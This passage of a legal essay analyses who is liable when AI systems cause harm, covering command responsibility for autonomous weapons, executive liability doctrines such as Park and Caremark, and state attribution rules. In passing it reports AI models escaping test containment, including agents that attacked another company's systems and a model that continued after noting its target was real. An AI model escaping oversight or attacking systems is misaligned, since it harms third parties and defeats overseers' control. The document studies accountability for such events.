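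The trial judges found Bemba guilty of murder and rape, not of poor supervision, because Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes of their forces. Spadaro notes that this is the prevailing view among judges and scholars. In *Halilović* (2005), the Yugoslavia tribunal held instead that commanders answer for their own failure to act, and that the seriousness of the troops' crimes determines how serious that failure was. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this reading because it punishes people only for their own wrongdoing.

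If commanders are liable for the crime itself, someone must first have committed a complete crime, and a machine cannot be guilty of one. This matters less if commanders are liable for neglect, because a court can then concentrate on their own conduct. Liability for neglect would also cover a new commander who learns that a weapon attacked civilians under a predecessor and leaves it in service, although existing case law generally requires the commander to have been in control when the crimes happened.

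Article 28 adds that the crimes must be a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control. This wording fits failures to prevent crimes, but a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it. Some judges in *Bemba* wanted a high probability that proper command would have prevented the crimes, while others thought that prosecutors did not have to prove causation.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

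Buchan and Tsagourias write about cyber weapons, software that attacks computer networks. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. It searched for particular Siemens controllers, made the centrifuges spin too fast and showed the operators false readings. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so whoever released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards.

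They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the relationship with soldiers. Soldiers also make their own decisions, within limits set by orders, training and supervision. A commander can give a weapon orders, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it, so most of the ten signs of control in *Bemba* can apply. Control becomes doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to supervise or, like Stuxnet, works inside a closed network.

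In their view, a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way remains under command, but a commander has no effective control over a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal, and so is not liable for what it does. By that standard, a military version of OpenAI's escaped models would probably count as under command, because the models were still trying to do well on their assigned test. A weapon with an unexplained goal would fall outside command. This exception works like the "frolic" defence for employers, and it excuses the commander when the loss of control is most complete. Kolt's worry about companies that give up control applies here, since a commander might escape liability by launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

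Spadaro replies that control over a tool is different in kind from control over a person. Commanders can also redirect and withdraw artillery, but that does not make artillery a subordinate. Some of the signs of control in *Bemba*, such as the power to promote troops or to represent their ideology, make sense only for people. Military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, with fear of punishment as a backup if training fails. An officer who delegates a task to a soldier also passes on some responsibility for it, which a machine cannot take on.

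The howitzer example is a good answer to the list of signs, but a howitzer does not choose its target. An AI agent that follows instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes refuses them, is more like a soldier than like the weapons that lawyers had in mind in 2020. That resemblance may still not be enough for a conviction, because the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. It is arguable whether that ban covers Article 28, but any defence lawyer would invoke it.

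### What a commander should know about a weapon

The "should have known" standard is easier to apply to machines. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept lack of technical expertise as an excuse. Commanders would have to learn what a weapon can and cannot do, and question its reports. If new software distinguishes civilian from military networks more accurately, a commander who fails to install it may be at fault for a later attack on a civilian network. A misidentified target in an exercise, a technical report of a defect or even press coverage could count as a warning.

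They do not expect commanders to foresee everything an adaptive weapon might do. If the weapon announces a target and strikes nanoseconds later, a court cannot infer that the commander knew in time. But they say a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that nobody had tested or could reliably predict. A court applying their standard can therefore fault the decision to use a weapon at all, which courts in civil negligence cases rarely do.

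Spadaro accepts much the same list of duties, but derives them from the commander's authority over the people who operate the weapon. Operators must know how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to switch it off. The commander can limit where and for how long they use it, and should obtain reports on its attacks. If a first malfunction kills civilians, the operator may have committed no crime, because nobody expected it. From then on, both operator and commander are on notice, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have fixed it. This resembles the old English rule that excused a dog's owner for its first bite, although a weapon's first malfunction can kill many people.

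### Punishing a machine

Article 28 also requires commanders to repress crimes or submit them to the authorities for prosecution. Spadaro points out that a commander cannot discipline an autonomous weapon or send it to court. She concludes that commanders lack effective control over such weapons because they could never carry out these duties.

Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the judges in *Bemba* defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. Correcting the software or withdrawing the weapon could therefore count as repression. If the weapon is inside an enemy's closed network, the commander might even have to warn the enemy about it.

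They seem to have the better argument on this point. *Bemba*, as Spadaro quotes it, defines effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them "or" submit them to the authorities, and a commander who can switch off a weapon can prevent its next attack. Retraining a model might prevent repetition better than imprisoning a soldier does. But it cannot express condemnation or give victims the satisfaction of a conviction, which are also reasons for punishing people.

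### A crime without a guilty mind

The requirement of an underlying crime is the hardest to meet. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does it intentionally. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. One is to argue that a weapon can have the necessary state of mind. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. They argue that a weapon can have such awareness because it can detect circumstances and predict consequences.

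They prefer the other solution, to require only the harmful act. Suppose a soldier kills civilians but is not to blame because he has a severe mental illness. They argue that his commander is still liable for failing to stop him, so the commander's liability cannot depend on the subordinate's guilt. They add that commanders must step in before a crime is complete, often without knowing who is about to commit it.

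Spadaro thinks this stretches an exception too far, because mental illness excuses a few soldiers in unusual circumstances, whereas no machine ever has a guilty mind. A court that ignored the attacker's state of mind would also be unable to tell a war crime from an accident. A soldier who destroys a bus with a missile commits the war crime of attacking civilians if he was aiming at the passengers, but not if he honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier.

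The argument that a weapon can have knowledge looks stronger than it did in 2020. In the worst of Anthropic's three incidents, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and then continued. If a weapon's log recorded that it had identified a hospital before attacking it, prosecutors would have evidence of something close to knowledge. Spadaro would still object that a guilty mind implies blame and that only people can be blameworthy, so a court applying command responsibility would have to accept that a crime can occur without a blameworthy perpetrator.

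Autonomy can also shield superiors from liability. Spadaro explains that an operator who honestly relied on a weapon that then attacked civilians has committed no crime, so the operator's superior is not liable either. She opposes changing the doctrine to make the superior liable, because that would punish people for harm they neither intended nor could foresee. She would rather require that a human have enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does, in which case that person's superior could be liable in the ordinary way. The state may be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime, since failing to take feasible precautions in an attack breaches the laws of war but is not an international crime.

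### Digital subordinates

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". It focuses on systems that recommend targets for people to approve, mainly Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call, Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known militants and marked as many as 37,000 men as potential militants. Analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to check that the target was male, although the system was wrong in up to 10% of cases.

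Scharf and Bazzy would require commanders to "train" a digital subordinate by having it designed and tested to comply with the laws of war. Commanders would also have to monitor it and intervene when necessary. Since it makes no sense to punish software, the duty to discipline would apply to the people behind it. Scharf and Bazzy would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too, because their choices shape which targets the system recommends. They reject strict criminal liability, which would allow convictions without proof of a guilty state of mind.

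The proposal keeps the commander's duties but loosens most of the limits on liability. A procurement officer who bought a system two years ago usually cannot stop an attack today, and so lacks the effective control that command responsibility requires. For this reason, Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise weapons, although they are otherwise willing to extend the doctrine. They make an exception for a programmer who shares control of the weapon with the commander during an operation. A developer that hosts a model for an army, monitors its use and can switch it off might come close to that exception, but one that has handed over a finished model would not.

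Article 28's civilian standard would also apply to most developers, so proof that they should have known about a defect would not be enough. Calling the software a subordinate also does not establish the underlying crime that command responsibility requires. Scharf and Bazzy write that these systems "are not making decisions autonomously". If so, the analyst who approves the target is the subordinate, and the ordinary doctrine already covers the analyst's superior. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which anyone could be held responsible.

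Scharf and Bazzy also suggest convicting people as accessories if they knowingly rely on a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely. They cite the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who helped arm the attackers of a village. But Katanga knew that the fighters intended to commit crimes, and software has no such intention. ICC judges have also generally refused to treat recklessness as enough. They require virtual certainty that the harm will occur, unless a particular crime has a different standard.

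A large number of strikes could help a prosecutor prove virtual certainty. A commander who approves one recommendation from a system with a 10% error rate risks striking a civilian. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, and a commander who knew the rate and approved strikes on the whole list could be practically certain that some targets were civilians. Courts have not decided whether approving strikes with that knowledge amounts to intentionally attacking civilians. If it does, the commander would be directly guilty, and prosecutors would not need to treat the system as a subordinate.

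### Is the gap any wider than before?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that war already involves many deaths for which no one is criminally responsible. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians, or a soldier may fire on a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank. Heller thinks autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen this gap. He expects them to narrow it because they should identify targets more accurately than frightened, tired or angry soldiers.

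In a 2025 reply, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, argues that armies mostly combine people and machines, so it makes little sense to ask which is more accurate alone. People choose the training data and define what a target looks like, and the system's recommendations then influence the people who approve attacks. Nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, and an error rate measured on test data may not hold on a new battlefield. Bo also rejects the assumption that the existing gap is inevitable, attributing it partly to governments' lack of will to deal with unintended harm to civilians.

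Heller is right that a civilian's death in war does not prove that somebody committed a crime. But his comparison depends on the number of mistakes as well as the rate. If AI halves the error rate and lets an army attack ten times as many targets, the army makes five times as many mistakes. A defect in a model can also cause every copy to make the same mistake until somebody corrects it, so it matters more that someone has a strong reason to look for defects.

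Bo warns that courts may blame whoever is nearest to the machine. Studies of aviation accidents found that investigators kept focusing on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Punishing analysts who had 20 seconds per target would likewise do little to improve the system or change the orders that set the pace. Bo wrote that no one had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so it remains unclear whom courts would blame.

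### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 their expert group affirmed that armies should use such weapons only within "a responsible chain of command and control". Spadaro finds support for a human chain of command in later papers from countries as different as China, France, Germany and Mexico.

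The group has since tried to turn that principle into more detailed rules. Its draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would require training for everyone in the responsible chain of command and states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". By March 2026 the draft referred to a chain of human command and control. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), welcomed the passage on responsibility but insisted that chains of command must always be human. The draft is closer to Spadaro's position than to the idea of digital subordinates, because it treats people as responsible for their own decisions about weapons.

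The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as weaker than the discussions behind it, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference in November did not authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed them, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

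At the end of 2026, governments agree that autonomous weapons belong within a responsible chain of command, but no treaty specifies what a commander must do to keep them there, and governments have not amended Article 28. A commander's lawyer could accept the 2019 principle and still argue that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

### Whether the threat of prison changes behaviour

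The threat of prison also deters people with few assets, but its effect depends on the chance of conviction. A commander with a 1% chance of being convicted and serving ten years faces an expected sentence of about five weeks, and the real chance may well be lower. Bemba's conviction was the ICC's first under Article 28, and the Appeals Chamber overturned it. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members of the ICC, though the court can sometimes try their citizens for crimes on a member's territory.

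The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons studied the ICC's overall effect in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). They used data from 1989 to 2011 on the intentional killing of civilians by governments and rebel groups in countries that had experienced civil war. They distinguished fear of prosecution from social pressure, such as the loss of support at home or abroad. Governments that had joined the court tended to kill fewer civilians, other things being equal. Rebel groups that wanted to be recognized as legitimate also seemed to respond to the court, but other rebel groups did not.

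The findings give some reason to think that international criminal law can save lives even when convictions are rare. The evidence is not firm, because governments choose whether to join the court, and those that did may already have been less inclined to kill civilians. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The study also measured the effect of the court as a whole, so it cannot show how much command responsibility contributed.

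The case for deterrence is harder to make for AI failures than for deliberate killing. A government that fears prosecution can stop ordering massacres, but a commander who fears it cannot make a weapon reliable by giving an order. The commander can still refuse to deploy the weapon without test results, limit where it operates and withdraw it after a malfunction. If enough commanders insisted on test results, developers would have to pay for better testing to win military contracts. This pressure would come from their customers, so the law would not need to treat developers as commanders. It would not affect a developer whose AI agent harms a civilian company in peacetime. In that case, prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law and the duties that company law imposes on executives.

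## Personal liability of AI company executives

A national legislature could model an offence for AI executives on command responsibility. Since software cannot commit a crime, the statute would have to define a harm to take the place of the subordinate's crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company's AI system caused that harm, and that the executive could have prevented it, knew or should have known of the danger, and did not take reasonable measures.

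Several people in a company may have been able to prevent the same harm. A research director can postpone a test, a security chief can disconnect the machines, and the chief executive can overrule both. An engineer whose objections they ignored would not be liable, because the engineer could not have stopped the test.

Three existing rules resemble parts of this offence. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict executives of food and drug violations that they had the power to prevent. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duty to oversee the company. In British finance, the Senior Managers Regime requires firms to name the executive responsible for each main area of risk.

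| | Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Delaware oversight duties | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Officers with authority to prevent or correct a violation | Directors, and officers within their own field | Senior executives of financial firms |
| What fault? | Failing to use that authority, even without knowledge | Bad faith | Failing to take reasonable steps |
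| What sanction? | A fine or up to a year in prison | Damages, paid to the company | Fines and bans from senior jobs |
| How often used? | 13 known drug and device prosecutions, 2000–2022 | Many lawsuits, but the first full trial ended in 2026 | Few fines |

### Convicting an officer who did not know

John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

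The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Burger's opinion held that prosecutors need only show that an officer had the "responsibility and authority" to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not do so. If the officer claims to have been powerless, prosecutors must prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. The principle came from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which a jury had convicted a drug company's president but could not agree on whether the company was guilty.

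The Philadelphia letter weakened Park's defense because almost the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities. He had learned that his system did not work but kept relying on it. An executive who hears that a model has escaped from one test, and leaves the next test to the same team without checking, would be in much the same position.

Prosecutors seldom charge executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2022) found 13 such prosecutions at six companies since 2000. All ended in convictions, with jail terms of up to nine months. In all but three, prosecutors also alleged that the executive was personally involved, which the doctrine does not require. Of the 16 largest drug company settlements between 2000 and 2015, only one led to convictions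 of executives under the doctrine.

Executives have gone to prison under the Park doctrine, though for short terms. An appeals court voted two to one to uphold three-month sentences for a father and son who ran an egg company, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*. Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) reports the sentence of the former head of the drug maker Indivior. In 2025, three executives of a company that sold faulty lead tests pleaded guilty. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, presents their cases as a continued use of the doctrine, but the charges were felonies based on knowledge or false statements, so they are weak evidence that prosecutors will pursue executives who did not know about the violations.

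Federal policy has also turned against such cases. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) notes that the order leaves the statutes unchanged, but that the Justice Department was also disbanding the branch that had brought many of the food and drug cases.

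The doctrine would rarely apply to AI companies, because it covers only a few federal statutes. It could apply to an executive whose company sells a diagnostic model as a medical device. For the doctrine to cover the July 2026 intrusions, Congress would first have to make it an offence to contain a model inadequately.

### Oversight duties and bad faith

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out the oversight duty in the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts the board to legal and other serious risks, and must not consciously ignore the system's warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to outside victims.

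In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that a board must oversee "mission-critical" risks itself rather than rely on what managers choose to report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this to companies for which AI is essential. Containing its models seems as central to a frontier developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

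However, carelessness is not enough for liability. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying for careless decisions, but not for consciously disregarding their duties. The second Boeing case shows how hard bad faith is to prove. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled a first oversight lawsuit for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and created a board safety committee. In January 2024, a panel blew off another Boeing jet in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

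Shareholders sued again, using the board's own safety reports to argue that it had ignored years of warnings. In August 2026 Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. She found that the board had paid attention to safety and that the reports did not reveal ongoing legal violations it had to stop. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, stress that even recklessness would not have been enough to make the directors liable. They contrast the decision with a 2025 case against the directors of Regions Bank, which a judge allowed to continue because the board had apparently delayed ending an illegal practice for 18 months while it looked for other revenue.

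An AI company's board could therefore receive alarming test results every month, discuss them, allow the tests to continue and probably escape liability. It would face a greater risk of liability if it knowingly broke a safety law to meet a release date, but few laws yet set rules for containing a model. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) studied every Delaware case under the Caremark doctrine and found that courts rarely impose liability, although fear of it has changed how boards work. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that Blue Bell's directors would win the first Caremark trial to be completed.

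Officers also owe the duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a 2025 case about the drug maker Teligent in which the judge allowed claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer to proceed. The judge dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include compliance with FDA rules.

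### Naming one person for each risk

Delaware courts decide after a harm whose job it was to prevent it, whereas British financial regulators make firms decide beforehand. They do this through the Senior Managers Regime, which followed the 2008 banking crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individuals responsible for decisions that banks made in committees. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement lists that person's responsibilities.

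If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it came into force, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

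A case like that of the bank TSB could arise at an AI company. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not ensuring that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. Anthropic's July incidents likewise involved a misunderstanding with an outside firm, about whether test machines were online. Under a similar regime, one named executive would have had to take reasonable steps to find out whether they were.

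The regime depends on a regulator that licenses firms and can remove their executives. Neither the United States nor Britain has such a regulator for frontier AI, so if a company named a responsible executive today, it would mostly be up to the company itself to hold that person accountable.

### Proposals after the July intrusions

Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that this made commercial sense for a smaller company but left nobody to condemn what had happened. It proposes a new offence for companies, based on a British law against failing to prevent fraud.

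Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. They would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could withdraw a model or put a convicted company on probation with a supervised safety programme.

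Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's proposal to treat AI systems as employees, partly because under that proposal a company's precautions would not affect its guilt. Diamantis would infer a company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which Slabe thinks prosecutors might struggle to prove. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Reconstructing the behaviour of so many agents is expensive.

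Slabe's proposed offence would apply only to companies, though he draws on the American cases against executives. He also led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison for negligently causing a death. A legislature could add a similar offence for AI executives, but making them prove their innocence would be harder to justify than making a company do so, because a company can produce records of its safeguards, while an executive who has left may have no access to them. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" applies to individuals, but only for war crimes.

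### An executive with earlier warnings

Suppose staff report that an AI model keeps looking for a way out of its test environment. Weeks later, an executive approves a test of the model's hacking ability with its refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The model escapes and damages another company's systems. Suppose too that a new statute covers this harm and applies one of the Rome Statute's two standards of fault.

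Under the military standard, the executive is at fault if they should have known of the danger. A reasonable executive who had read the report would have asked whether the barrier could withstand a determined attempt to escape. A conviction is therefore likely unless the executive took reasonable measures, such as having outsiders attack the barrier first. An executive who never received the report might still be at fault for not asking about earlier tests.

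Under the civilian standard, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew of the danger or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A report that the model had tried to escape might not be clear enough, but a report that it had already escaped once through the same kind of connection probably would be. An executive who never received a report would have a good defence, even if they had discouraged staff from sending one.

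Axios reported earlier signs of trouble at OpenAI, but applying either standard would require knowing what the signs were and who saw them. Under the *Park* test, an executive's authority to stop the test or repair the barrier would be enough for liability.

### What a punishment has to be worth

In the accident model's running example, a $50 million yearly safety programme cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. An executive who owns 2% of the developer's shares bears $1 million of that cost. Suppose that after an accident the executive has a 50% chance of punishment (q = 0.5), and would pay an amount S to avoid it. The programme lowers the chance of an accident by 0.008, so fear of punishment alone justifies it only if

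0.008 × 0.5 × S ≥ $1 million

which means that S must be at least $250 million. Few people have that much, though some founders do.

This calculation leaves out the executive's share of the company's damages. If q is 0.5, the programme saves the company $40 million a year in expected damages under strict liability, and the executive's share of that saving is $800,000. The threat of punishment then has to provide only the remaining $200,000 of incentive, so an S of $50 million is enough. The calculation also assumes that courts punish careful and careless executives alike. If executives who ran the programme were never punished, S would need to be $200 million instead of $250 million.

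Other omitted factors make deterrence harder. Prosecutors charge executives much less often than companies pay, and if an executive's chance of punishment were 5%, S would have to be $2.5 billion. A bonus for releasing a model on time also adds to the cost of delay. On the other hand, executives may fear prison more than its probability warrants, or want to prevent harm for its own sake.

The result depends heavily on who makes the decision. A manager with 0.01% of the shares bears only $5,000 of the cost, so an S of $1.25 million is enough. Personal punishment should therefore influence salaried managers far more than founders with large holdings, provided the managers have authority to spend the money.

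Punishing unsafe practices before an accident helps even more. Park's prosecution did not depend on anyone falling ill. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of discovering that the programme was missing, the executive with 2% of the shares would run it to avoid a punishment they considered as bad as losing $5 million.

### Insurance and reimbursement

A fine or damages award deters an executive only if the executive has to pay it. Delaware law lets a company reimburse its officers for fines and damages owed to outsiders if they acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. An officer convicted under *Park* without knowing of the violation might qualify. A company cannot reimburse damages that its directors owe to the company itself, since it would just be giving the money back, but it can buy directors' and officers' insurance that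 covers those damages.

Insurers have paid to settle many oversight lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). Policies usually exclude deliberate crimes and fraud only after a final court ruling establishes them, so executives have another reason to settle before then. An insurer could encourage safety by charging more to cover executives of careless companies, but the company normally pays the premium rather than the executives.

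British financial regulators forbid firms from paying their managers' regulatory fines or insuring against them. An American law on AI executives could include the same rule. Without it, prison and bans from the industry would be the only sanctions that executives were sure to bear themselves.

### How executives might protect themselves

An executive who fears punishment can spend other shareholders' money to avoid it. One who owns 2% of the shares and would pay $5 million to escape a punishment would be willing to spend up to $250 million of the company's money, because only 2% of that loss is theirs. Some of the money might go to better containment, but some might go to legal opinions or to delaying a useful model whose risks are small.

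Meta's shareholders similarly claimed that the company overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025). The two sides settled just after the trial began, so no court decided whether the claim was true. Scott+Scott's *Case Study* reports that the settlement was for $190 million.

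Executives can also make sure that nobody sends them bad news in writing. Venable (2017), a law firm, cites a memo in which the Justice Department complained that prosecutors struggle to prove intent because senior executives are often "insulated" from daily operations. Rules that require proof of knowledge encourage executives to stay uninformed. Zurn's judgment reduces this problem for boards because she refused to treat thorough safety reporting as proof of disloyalty: "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The *Park* doctrine reduces it for officers because an officer with authority over a danger gains little by not knowing about it.

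Naming a responsible person risks creating a scapegoat. A company could appoint a head of containment with no budget or power to stop a test, and blame that person when a model escapes. Regulators could refuse to approve such an appointment. Courts could apply the *Park* test and acquit anyone who was powerless, which would lead prosecutors to pursue whoever controlled the budget.

### Power in a company its founders control

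Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that leaves ordinary shareholders almost no control. Fortune reported that a trust elects most of the board, while a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders could not have prevented a harmful test, nor could a founder just by voting at a shareholders' meeting. A founder who also runs part of the company and can cancel the test would be liable as an executive under a *Park*-style statute because of that power.

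Anthropic's trustees are a harder case. They cannot cancel next week's test, but they could replace directors who keep tolerating dangerous tests. They may not directly own Anthropic shares, so safety spending would not reduce their wealth and even a small punishment might influence them. But they know less than managers about daily operations. A legislature would also have to decide whether the power to choose directors counts as the power to prevent harm.

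The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their vote. A founder whose stake fell from 2% to 0.4% would bear $200,000 of the $50 million programme instead of $1 million, and the punishment that would be enough by itself to justify the programme would fall from $250 million to $50 million. The founder's share of any damages would shrink in the same proportion, so the company's liability would give them less personal reason to take care.

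## When an AI system's conduct counts as a state's conduct

Suppose a government's AI agent shuts down computers in another country's hospitals. The injured country would claim against the state that used the agent, because a statute on AI executives would not help it and the official who launched the agent may have committed no crime. The claim would rely on the 2001 Articles, drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law, which binds every state.

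The claimant country must show both attribution and breach, and attribution establishes only whose conduct the attack was. The claimant must also prove intent or carelessness if the obligation itself requires a particular state of mind. Otherwise, according to the commentary that the United Nations publishes with the Articles, "it is only the act of a State that matters". The claimant does not always have to show damage. For example, a state that has promised to pass a law breaks that promise by not passing it. A state cannot excuse its conduct by showing that its own law allowed it.

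### Routes to attribution

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's? | Does it still count if they exceed their instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, from ministers to local police | Yes, if they acted in an official capacity |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to do government work, such as private prison guards | Yes, if they were using that power |
| 8 | Private persons acting on the state's instructions | Only if the excess was incidental to the task |
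| 8 | Private persons under the state's direction or control | Yes, if the state had effective control of the operation |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | Yes, as far as the state adopts it |

A state's organs include courts, legislatures and regional governments as well as soldiers. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, reminded the United States that it was responsible for what Arizona's governor did. A state is therefore as responsible for an AI agent run by a city police force as for one run by the defence ministry. Whether Article 5 applies to a body depends on its legal powers rather than who owns it. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as the state's conduct but its ticket sales do not.

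The rule on exceeded instructions, in Article 7, grew out of disputes about corrupt and violent officials. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. By contrast, Iran was not responsible when an employee of the government-controlled airline Iran Air demanded extra money for a seat that a passenger had already booked, because the employee was acting privately. Spain defended the broad rule in 1898, arguing that outsiders can rarely prove whether an official acted on orders. That reason applies at least as well to an AI agent, because the injured state will not have seen the agent's instructions.

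Article 11 covers conduct that was not originally a state's own but that the state later adopts. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it did attribute the continued occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided that it should continue. A government could become responsible for an AI agent's theft of data in the same way if it kept using the data and defended the theft as its own operation, but not if it only praised the theft.

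### How much control is enough

Most frontier developers are private companies, so a government would usually be responsible for their conduct only under Article 8. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests. Under the commentary, any one of them is enough, and control has been the most disputed.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them choose targets. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ rejected Nicaragua's claim that this made the contras' abuses of civilians American acts. The United States was responsible for its own support, but it would be responsible for the abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they happened. This test is stricter than the effective control test for a commander's liability. A group that depends completely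 on a state can also count as one of its organs, but the court found that the contras did not qualify.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict. In *Tadić* (1999), it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's links with the Bosnian Serb forces. The appeals judges held that overall control of an organised group was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but it did not have to direct each act. Otherwise, they reasoned, states could avoid responsibility by pointing to the lack of specific instructions.

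The ICJ rejected that reasoning in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), Bosnia's case against Serbia. It accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a war, but said the test stretched the link between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia also argued that because genocide consists of many separate acts, the court should consider control over the whole campaign. The court refused to relax its own test even for genocide, and did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia.

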